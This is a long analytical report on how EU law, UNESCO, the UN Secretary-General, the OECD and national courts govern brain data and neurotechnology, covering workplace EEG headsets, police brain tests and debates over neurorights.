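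Under the Act's preamble, emotions include happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. Its example of an excluded system is one that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A product like SmartCap is therefore outside the ban and does not need the safety exception.

Attention appears on neither list. A person can concentrate while happy or miserable, which suggests that attention is not an emotion. But the Commission's guidelines list an emotion recognition system that infers students' interest and attention as an example of a prohibited use. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the example may cover only systems that detect attention through emotions such as boredom. An employer who bought headphones that score staff's focus would take a legal risk, though a smaller one than with headphones that score stress.

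The distinction is hard to apply to EEG because one measurement can support several labels. For example, a crude focus score can be a simple fatigue index inverted. A company could sell the index as fatigue detection, which the Act permits, and the inverted version as attention tracking, which it may not permit. Regulators would have to consider what the employer uses the number for as well as what the seller calls it.

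Some products may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires a system to infer how to generate its output. The preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A headband that applies a fixed formula and sounds an alarm when the result exceeds a set threshold might fall outside the Act for this reason, but a decoder trained on recordings would not.

### Lie detectors and the delayed duties

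The AI Act lists police use of AI "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk but does not ban it. It treats lie detectors for border and asylum officials the same way. The category probably includes an AI-based P300 test, although that test is meant to detect knowledge rather than lies. Listing a tool as high-risk does not authorise its use, so a member state can still prohibit it.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, keep technical documentation, state its accuracy in the instructions and design it so that a person can oversee it. These duties would expose some of the weaknesses of the brain tests that Indian police use, since regulators could demand documents about an algorithm that outside scientists have never seen. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a minimum, and it lets makers of police lie detectors check their own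 compliance. It also doesn't require an independent laboratory to replicate the results, and Palmer found that BEOS and P300 tests lacked such replication.

Other high-risk uses include AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence and AI that monitors workers' performance and behaviour. A fatigue cap could count as worker monitoring if managers used it to judge drivers. The Act bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality traits. A parole board that relied only on a brain-based measure of impulse control might break this rule. If the board used the measure to supplement a criminal record, the system would more likely count as high-risk rather than banned.

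None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as police lie detection and worker monitoring. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, including many medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line, so a police force that buys a lie detector before the duties begin could have several years to comply.

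The delay did not suspend the data protection laws or the ban on emotion recognition. However, the Act exempts systems used only for national security, so an intelligence agency that bought a brain decoder would not have to follow any of these rules.

### The European ethics advice

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, thinks rules on personal data are too narrow for what it calls neuro-AI infrastructures. These are the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business arrangements through which companies collect brain data and reuse them in AI products. In a September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group compares the potential of these infrastructures to that of large language models and wants a response across several areas of regulation.

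This approach is easiest to justify when several companies share the work. One might sell a headset, a second store the EEG data, a third train a model on it and a fourth sell the model's scores to employers. The GDPR assigns duties to each of them, but a customer who agreed to the headset's terms may never hear of the other three. Regulators who looked at only one company at a time could also miss how much the companies can infer together.

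The group's other reason is that some systems act on the user as well as record brain activity. A meditation app might change its music whenever the wearer's EEG shifts, then learn which changes keep that person listening. The Ethics Advice Mechanism statement describes such feedback as a way to personalise influence and shape thinking. A law about who may see the recording would not prevent this, because the company could influence the wearer without sharing anything.

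The group acknowledges that many of these capabilities are unevenly developed, and says that rules should be proportionate to both what exists and what is plausible. That is sensible given how badly EEG decoders perform, but it doesn't settle which capabilities the rules should address. A regulator preparing for a headset that reads inner speech would write very different rules from one dealing with an unreliable focus score. A rule about "infrastructure" is also harder to enforce than a duty on a named company. The statement is advisory, so the Commission does not have to act on it.

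### What UNESCO recommends on data, work and children

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UNESCO's 194 member states negotiated the text word by word, according to a brochure promoting the Recommendation (Canada, Germany and UK National Commissions for UNESCO, 2026).

The Recommendation covers more data than the American state laws do. It applies to neural data and to eye movements, heart rate variability and other signals from which someone can infer a mental state. These signals raise similar ethical problems, according to the brochure hosted by UNESCO's British commission. A focus score from a webcam would therefore get the same protection as one from a headband, whereas California and Montana expressly exclude the webcam score from their neural data rules. Under the Recommendation, member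 states should require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares either kind of data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies.

At work, the Recommendation is stricter than EU law about fatigue caps. The main provisions are these:

- Employers should introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them, and only to promote their health, well-being, privacy and safety.
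- Each worker must actively opt in and can opt out at any time.
- Employers may not use the data for purposes that workers have not agreed to, or collect them outside the workplace and working hours.
- They may not share the data outside the business without the worker's explicit approval and a legal basis.

The brochure accepts that fatigue monitoring could make truck drivers safer. But an employer would violate the opt-in rule by making the caps compulsory, as one mine did in 2012, or by monitoring drivers' fatigue on their way home without their agreement. If the caps work, the rule could leave some drivers less safe, because the driver most likely to fall asleep may opt out. The rule is easier to defend while there is so little independent evidence that the caps prevent crashes. But a right to refuse may not help workers who expect to lose shifts for using it, which is presumably why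 the Recommendation also calls for joint decisions with workers' representatives.

For children, UNESCO would allow medical uses and other well-justified, scientifically proven ones, such as helping pupils with learning difficulties. It advises schools against using neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children. A classroom headband that showed a teacher which pupils had stopped concentrating would be hard to reconcile with these provisions. The EU's ban may cover such a headband only if attention counts as an emotion, but UNESCO's provisions would apply either way.

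Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, written by lawyers at Covington, also lists the framework's provisions on advertising, under which states should prohibit marketing to people while they sleep and the use of neural data in recommender systems to manipulate them.

The provision most relevant to policing is much vaguer. Under it, states should ensure that nobody uses neurotechnology for social control, to force people to conform (in their political opinions, for example), or for "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". Because of that last phrase, a government could pass a law authorising the surveillance and then argue that it was neither unlawful nor arbitrary. Human rights lawyers would answer that a law can itself be arbitrary if it is disproportionate, but the provision does not define when a brain test becomes disproportionate.

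### The Secretary-General's report on justice systems

António Guterres's report to the General Assembly (A/81/351, 27 August 2026) is far more specific about suspects and prisoners. The Assembly had asked in December 2024 how justice systems might use neurotechnology and what safeguards they need. The previous report in the series gave the subject one short section. Inside BCI reports that the new report is devoted to the subject and makes ten recommendations to member states.

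In the first, Guterres asks states to ban any use of neurotechnology in their justice systems on people who are forced or pressured to accept it. He names five kinds of use, and the table gives examples from existing practice or plausible extensions of it.

| Use to prohibit if compulsory or coercive | Example |
|---|---|
| Brain-based deception detection | Ordering a suspect to take an fMRI lie test |
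| Prediction | Making a prisoner undergo a scan before a parole hearing |
| Decoding that claims to read thoughts, intentions or memories | Forcing a suspect to take a BEOS test |
| Neuromodulation, which alters brain activity | Stimulating a prisoner's brain to reduce aggression |
| Arbitrary or unlawful cognitive surveillance | Monitoring detainees' mental states without legal authority |

Because of the words "claims to", police could not escape the prohibition by conceding that their equipment does not really read memories. Under the recommendation, a judge would also not have to decide whether a brain response is more like blood or speech, a problem American courts face under the Fifth Amendment, because it would be enough that the state compelled the test.

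It is less clear how the prohibition applies to existing recordings. If police order a headset company to hand over a customer's EEG, they compel the company, and the customer may have worn the headset voluntarily. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article, reports Guterres's warning that governments could obtain data from wellness or gaming devices, or that the data could be used as evidence in court without enough recognition of their sensitivity. His main response is to recommend separately that states give neural data the highest level of legal protection and set clear limits on collecting, processing, selling, storing, keeping, reusing and sharing them. That recommendation does not rule out a warrant for stored EEG.

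### Consent in custody

Guterres asks that consent to brain tests be free, prior, informed, explicit and revocable, and that the person learn the risks, have an independent lawyer of their choosing and have a way to seek redress. He does not ask states to ban tests that a person agrees to. Custody is inherently coercive, so anyone who relies on consent given there should have to prove to the highest standard that it was genuine.

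The UN Human Rights Council had already emphasised, in the preamble to resolution 58/6, that every neurotechnological intervention on a person requires explicit consent, "which can be revoked at any time". Guterres adds to this by placing the burden of proof on those who claim that a detainee consented.

India's rules after *Selvi* already require access to a lawyer and a magistrate's record of consent. The UN standard would add a duty to explain the test's risks, which for BEOS should include the lack of independent evidence that it works. It would also let a suspect stop halfway through. Neither change would help someone who agrees because officers have threatened a beating, unless the court investigates what happened before the magistrate arrived. Revoking consent after the test is even harder, because police who delete the recording would still remember that it pointed them to a particular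 field.

A complete ban would avoid these difficulties, and there is a reasonable case for one while no brain test has been independently validated. The argument against a ban is that some suspects ask for tests to try to clear their names. But an unreliable test should not clear anyone either, so Guterres's recommendation on evidence offers stronger protection against both wrongly incriminating and wrongly clearing suspects.

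### Limits on evidence

Guterres wants independent scientists to review a neurotechnology method's validity, reliability, reproducibility and known limitations before a court admits evidence from it. He also wants them to check whether the method suits the setting and the kind of person tested. Steven Laken's lie detector failed in the *Semrau* case partly because laboratory volunteers are unlike real defendants, and the recommendation would routinely require that comparison. BEOS could not pass the review while its algorithm remains secret, and the P300 test used in Dubai would need trials run by someone other than the police or the manufacturer.

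This standard would apply to both sides, so defendants would also lose weak evidence in their favour. Courts could still consider some neuroscientific evidence. According to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law*, Guterres discusses Canadian courts, which consider such evidence in criminal and civil cases without treating it as decisive. A scan showing a brain injury, for example, can help a judge assess a defendant's capacity without anyone claiming to know what the defendant was thinking.

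Guterres also recommends that states bar neural data from any proceedings if officers obtained them through torture or ill-treatment, or by violating freedom of thought and opinion. Inside BCI describes the exclusion as applying to neural data, and it is unclear whether it would also cover physical evidence, such as a knife, that police found because of a forced test. This matters because Indian courts already admit physical evidence found with the help of a voluntary test. If judges excluded only the brain recording, police would still have a reason to force a test to get a lead.

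Guterres also asks for oversight, monitoring and public reporting wherever states lawfully use these tools. Public reporting may be the most practical of his proposals. A journalist had to establish that Indian police had used BEOS in at least 700 investigations. If governments published such figures, it would be easier to check how often the tests were wrong.

### The OECD's study of companies

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a paper on governing brain data in October 2026. LaCasse writes in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the study involved 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies generally sort their data into physiological data, non-physiological data, technical data about the device, and data inferred from the other types, such as a person's emotions.

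Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation was struck that the companies reported contact with medical device regulators, but almost none with data protection authorities. Sixteen companies are too few to represent the industry, and a firm that makes hospital equipment would deal more with medical regulators. Still, if the pattern is common, the European authorities responsible for the GDPR may know little about what these companies do with recordings.

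The OECD's recommendations are milder than the UN's. They include clarifying how the law classifies brain data and which company in a chain is responsible, adopting common technical standards, and improving secure sharing and international cooperation. The OECD paper recommends rules that depend on the risk and context of each use, and says one set is unlikely to suit them all. This approach would help a hospital and a games company, whose data and purposes differ greatly, but it gives less guidance on whether some uses are unacceptable in any context, as Guterres believes.

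### What binds whom, and how governments and companies have responded

| Measure | Whom it binds | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies, employers and most public bodies that handle data about people in the EU | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU directive on police data | Member states, and police through national law | Depends on national law |
| AI Act's ban on emotion recognition | Sellers, employers and schools in the EU | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
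| AI Act's high-risk duties | Nobody until December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| European ethics advice, UNESCO Recommendation, A/81/351 and OECD paper | Nobody | None |

The maximum fine under the AI Act for selling a banned system is normally €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so a headset start-up with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €140,000 for selling a banned emotion detector.

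Unenforceable documents can still affect the law. Inside Privacy suggests that the UNESCO Recommendation could become a starting point for binding legislation, or help regulators argue that a company has broken an existing law such as the GDPR. It adds that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the AI Act. In *Mind over machine*, a UN News article, Lennon overstates the lack of regulation by stating that manufacturers are free to sell people's data "without restriction", which was already untrue in the EU and several American states.

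Governments have so far responded mainly with votes and plans. UNESCO is offering countries ways to assess how ready they are to apply its Recommendation. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator expects to consult the public on guidance about brain data in early 2027, LaCasse reports. The United States, where many headset companies are based, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. UN officials presented Guterres's report to a General Assembly committee on 15 October 2026, and his recommendations have no timetable. That same month, police in Kerala publicised their first use of brain mapping to catch a murder suspect.

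Companies told the OECD that they want clearer rules on how brain data are classified and how medical, AI and privacy laws fit together. Their request is partly self-interested, since certainty lowers their costs, but the disputed status of raw EEG under the GDPR suggests that the complaint is fair. Guterres also wants states to press companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for ways their products could harm people's rights and acting to prevent that harm. For a headset maker, that would include deciding, before any police request arrives, whether it needs to keep raw recordings.

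## What the law should protect: new rights, brain data or inferences

Legislators have chosen different things to protect. Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity, most American states with neural data laws protect a type of data, and the EU bans a particular use of AI at work and in schools. Lawyers and ethicists disagree about which approach is best, and about whether a law on brain recordings can protect the mind at all.

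### New rights for the mind

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposed four rights:

- Cognitive liberty, which they treat mainly as the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology.
- Mental privacy, which protects people against illegitimate access to their brain information, including signals they do not consciously control.
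- Mental integrity, which protects people against unauthorised and harmful changes to their brain activity.
- Psychological continuity, which protects a person's identity from disruption by such technology.

Ienca and Andorno accept that existing privacy law could in principle cover data decoded from a brain. They still argue for a new right because privacy rules were written for information outside the person, such as a letter or a bank record. Brain information is hard to separate from the neural activity that produces it, which they call the "inception problem". A P300 response is involuntary, unlike writing a letter. They also point to genetics, where new technology led the international community to recognise a new right in 1997, the right not to know one's own genetic information.

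Yuste and his colleagues have campaigned for a different list, the five rights that Chile's senators first wanted to adopt. Only mental privacy appears on both lists under the same name. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* reports that the Neurorights Foundation reviewed seven human rights treaties and concluded that they don't protect brain data enough.

Critics answer that new rights cause "rights inflation", meaning that governments may take all human rights less seriously if every important interest becomes one. Both sides use tests that the legal scholar Philip Alston proposed in 1984. A new right should reflect a fundamental value, add something to existing law, be capable of winning wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Ienca and Andorno believe their four rights pass. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), Bublitz applied the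 same tests to Yuste's five rights and concluded that none passed. He objects, for example, that a right to free will would bring a centuries-old philosophical dispute into court.

Ienca and Andorno reply that cognitive liberty cannot cause rights inflation, because every other freedom depends on it and no existing right fully covers it. This answers the objection that the right is repetitive better than the objection that it is vague, because a judge would still have to work out whether a compulsory fatigue cap violates it. Mental privacy is clearer, and even Bublitz accepts that people could base identifiable claims on it, though he objects that the general right to privacy already includes it.

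A right to mental privacy might not stop the police from scanning a suspect's brain either. Ienca and Andorno quote the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, who wants the skull to be "a domain of absolute privacy" that even a court order could not breach, but they do not go that far. Because most privacy rights can give way to a strong public interest, they see good initial reasons to let courts order a painless scan of someone reasonably suspected of a serious crime. They find no clear answer to whether such a scan would violate the right against forced self-incrimination. The outcome in one of the most important cases for surveillance would therefore depend on that much older right.

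### Reading existing rights more carefully

Yuste's initiative argued that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights cannot deal with neurotechnology because its drafters could hardly have imagined it in 1948. Bublitz replies that drafters write rights in abstract terms so that judges can apply them to things nobody foresaw. He quotes an 1890 article, the founding text of American privacy law, which already described a person's right to decide how far to share "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions".

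He also doubts that brain data differ enough from search histories, location records or bank data to need a separate framework. If the GDPR fails to treat some brain recordings as sensitive, the EU could add "neurodata" to its list of special categories. New human rights also have a drawback, because they restrict what elected legislators may decide. A very strong right to mental privacy could obstruct useful research or a legitimate criminal investigation.

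In Europe, supporters of this view rely on freedom of thought as well as privacy. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* explains that, under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may sometimes limit how people act on their beliefs but may never interfere with the thinking itself. Bublitz defended freedom of thought partly as a precondition for democracy in a July 2026 lecture, summarised in Open Knowledge Foundation's *Freedom of thought in the age of neurotechnology* (2026).

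The European Court of Human Rights' version of the rule against self-incrimination could apply to brain tests. The Court lets states compel evidence that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood or documents seized under a warrant. But in *Funke v. France* it found a violation where the authorities tried to make a man hand over foreign bank statements himself. On one reading, which Ienca and Andorno discuss, the rule depends on whether the police need the suspect's active cooperation. Because an uncooperative suspect can ruin a brain test, a lawyer could argue that a forced test breaks the rule.

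The main weakness of relying on interpretation is that someone has to bring the right case, and judges may then disagree. The US Supreme Court, for example, has not decided whether a compelled brain test counts as testimony. An absolute right may also tempt judges to define thought narrowly, since they would have to forbid every intrusion into it. They might hold that a fatigue level or a P300 is not thought.

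Bublitz accepts that current law may have gaps, but would fill them with ordinary legislation. He suggests starting with a concrete problem, checking what existing law provides, and amending it where it falls short. *Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws* takes a middle position, supporting special laws for brain data, like those for genetic data, but not necessarily a new human right.

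The Emotiv ruling mostly supports Bublitz, because the judges could have reached much of it without Chile's amendment. His 2022 forecast has held up less well. He suspected neurotechnology would need another decade to become sophisticated enough to cause widespread human rights concerns, but Indian police had already used BEOS in hundreds of investigations. Even a crude test can cause serious harm if a judge believes it.

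The two camps are closer than their language suggests. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste welcome a UN advisory committee's recommendation for "general comments" on freedom of thought and on the mental integrity of people with disabilities. General comments are authoritative interpretations of existing treaties, and lawyers can cite them in national courts. *Neurorights*, a 2026 article on Brazil, notes that some scholars now treat neurorights as existing human rights in a new form.

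### Inferences from any kind of data

A third group thinks both camps pay too much attention to the brain. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, considers protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient, because AI can infer so much about mental activity from other data. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, recounts how the American retailer Target worked out that customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins, when the customers thought they were telling the shop only what they had bought.

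He also cites studies that used Facebook likes to infer political party correctly 85% of the time and drug use 65% of the time. The drug use result is only modestly better than guessing, which would be right half the time if the two groups were equally large. But neither inference required a headset, and companies hold likes and shopping records for far more people than have ever worn one.

Ienca later joined this group. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) proposes a legal category called "cognitive biometrics". It covers neural data and any other data from body sensors that could be used to infer a mental state, such as eye movements recorded by a virtual reality headset or heart rate recorded by a watch. The paper reviews the privacy policies of 17 brands. All the makers of brain headsets and fitness trackers collected such data in at least some circumstances. Five of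 the six makers of virtual and augmented reality headsets either collected it or had policies vague enough to allow it.

Magee and colleagues want legislators to classify cognitive biometrics as sensitive data. Companies would need explicit consent, could collect only what a stated purpose required, and would have to keep the data secure. Users could see, correct and delete their data. The proposal leaves out data that does not come from a body sensor, such as Facebook likes and shopping records, so it does not go as far as Solove's criticism.

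Some people in the industry also favour broader rules. In *Beyond neural data*, Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) want to protect people from inferences about their mental and health states, whichever technology produces them. Thomas Oxley founded Synchron, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in rules that do not single out brain devices. That interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, though not to reject it.

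Such a law risks covering almost everything. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, points out that the nervous system is involved in nearly every bodily function, including typing and moving a mouse. If keyboard software needed explicit consent because typing speed can reveal tiredness, people would get so many requests that they would stop reading them. Magee and colleagues reply that biometric laws already have similar ambiguities, and that regulators could publish guidance on which data count.

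Guidance would probably work for eye tracking, which researchers already know can reveal attention, but less well for inferences that nobody has discovered yet. Solove stresses that AI finds patterns people do not expect, which makes it nearly impossible to decide in advance which data are sensitive. He also argues that consent becomes a farce when a company can infer things the customer never agreed to reveal.

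These criticisms also weaken the proposal for cognitive biometrics, because it relies on consent and a category of sensitive data. They do less damage to its limits on how companies may use the data, since those limits apply regardless of what the customer understood. American legislators have not settled whether to cover inferences. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* finds that some state bills include information inferred from behaviour in their definitions of neural data, while others exclude it.

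### Rules about use

José Muñoz, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues in *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026) that the law should regulate brain data according to its use. He writes for neuroscientists, whose work is complicated by legal definitions that vary from state to state. He believes that rules based on use can protect both basic researchers and the people whose data they study "without freezing science".

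Suppose a university keeps brain scans for a study of reading, and an insurer buys copies to set premiums. A law that depends only on where data come from treats the two alike, while a law based on use could leave the university mostly alone and forbid the insurer from using the scans to set premiums. Victory reaches a similar conclusion after comparing four state definitions, and advises lawmakers to be clear about which uses or outcomes worry them.

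Muñoz does not oppose protection for brain data, and he contributed to a brief supporting Girardi against Emotiv. He thinks the way the Court reached its decision should change how neuroscientists view the new laws. The Court's consent rule depends on how the data is used, but it is an awkward model for Muñoz's purposes because the use it restricts is research.

Ienca argues that decoding someone's thoughts is wrong largely regardless of what happens to the result. He quotes the philosopher Michael Lynch, who imagines someone reading all your thoughts and feelings by telepathy and says that "your existence as a distinct person would begin to shrink". On this view, a detective who decoded a suspect's private thoughts and then shredded the transcript would still have harmed the suspect.

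Supporters of use-based rules could answer that collecting, storing and decoding a recording are all uses, and that a law could require a permitted purpose for each. This is a good answer, but it makes use-based rules less distinctive, because the GDPR already ties each use of personal data to a purpose. Researchers would also face rules as soon as they began recording.

Ienca proposes two sets of rules. Decoding what someone is thinking would require informed consent for a particular purpose. For statistical inferences about traits or risks, authorities would assess whether the inference was necessary and proportionate, and independent overseers would check that nobody reused the data for another purpose. He doubts that a single neurorights framework can cover both.

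### Three cases under five sets of rules

The four positions are easier to judge against three cases. In the first, detectives threaten a suspect until he agrees to an EEG recognition test. In the second, a mining company makes its drivers wear EEG headsets. In the third, police obtain a customer's stored EEG from a headset company.

"Conditions" in the table means that the rules allow the practice subject to certain requirements. "Silent" means that they do not specifically address it, though criminal procedure or employment law might. The Colorado and California rows cover state privacy and workplace laws and mention the US Constitution where relevant. The Indian row covers only *Selvi*, not the country's general data protection law.

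| Rules | Police pressure a suspect into a test | Employer requires a headset | Police obtain recordings from a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Silent | Silent on headsets; conditions some decisions based on scores from October 2027 | Silent |
| Colorado | Silent; Fifth Amendment unsettled | Mostly silent; may condition it if EEG is a biometric identifier | Silent; Fourth Amendment probably requires a warrant |
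| California | Silent; Fifth Amendment unsettled | Conditions it | Silent; Fourth Amendment probably requires a warrant |
| European Union | Conditions it | Forbids it for inferring emotions; conditions it for fatigue | Conditions it |
| India | Forbids it | Silent | Silent |

In ten of the 15 entries, the law fails or mostly fails to address the case. The EU has the fewest gaps, but its rules on police data leave much to national legislation, which could authorise a test that *Selvi* would forbid. India has the clearest rule on suspects, though it depends on the magistrate finding out about the threats. A Chilean judge might still read the constitutional amendment as forbidding what happens in the first case, since the Supreme Court called the amendment a direct mandate of protection.

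### Which position best explains the gaps

Broader definitions of neural data would fill almost none of these gaps. All three cases involve EEG, the standard example of neural data. Colorado's privacy act exempts public bodies and mostly excludes employees, and adding heart rate and eye movements to the definition would not change either exclusion.

The arguments of Solove and of Magee and colleagues are stronger when the equipment changes. California's neural data rule would not cover an employer who replaced the headsets with cameras that estimate focus. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work would still apply if the cameras detected anger or boredom, because it covers biometric data in general. Changing the equipment is therefore a real way around the law, but it is not the main reason the table has so many gaps.

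The table offers little support for creating new rights. Chile has the only constitutional text in the table that mentions brain activity, yet it has no specific rule for any of the three cases. India's judges banned forced tests by interpreting existing rights, which is how Bublitz thinks the law should develop, but interpretation has not yet settled the question in the United States. Constitutional rights also bind governments more reliably than employers, so they offer weaker protection against headsets that employers require workers to wear.

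Focusing on use best explains where the law protects people and where it leaves gaps. The clearest protections come from rules about a particular use or setting: tests on suspects in India, emotion recognition at work in the EU, and workplace AI in California. Most of the gaps appear where legislators wrote rules for companies and their customers, but someone else wants the data or the test. In Chile, the gaps exist because Congress has not yet written detailed rules for any use. Muñoz's argument should add that a law must also name the user, because a recognition test has very different consequences when a detective runs it than when a memory clinic does.

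Use-based rules are weakest when police obtain recordings from a company, because a limit on the company's uses would not bind the police. A limit on police use might be hard to enforce, because detectives who used the recording only as a lead might never have to mention it in court. Magee and colleagues' proposal to process raw signals on the customer's device by default is more practical. The company would then have no recording to hand over, though police with a warrant could still search the device. Researchers would also lose data that some customers would gladly have shared.

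Employers may also get around a list of forbidden uses by relabelling what a headset measures, and a legislature cannot list uses that nobody has invented. Judges will sometimes need to apply a general right until legislators update the law. An existing right to privacy may work as well as a new right to mental privacy, if judges accept that it covers signals a person never chose to express.

As stated by their supporters, the four positions don't address whether a test works. A suspect who freely agrees to BEOS has arguably given up his claim to mental privacy, and *Selvi* allows the test. Lawmakers could require independent proof of accuracy before police use a test, as Guterres recommends for evidence in court. This requirement would fit most easily into a law based on use, because a method accurate enough for choosing a driver's rest breaks may be far too unreliable for a murder case.
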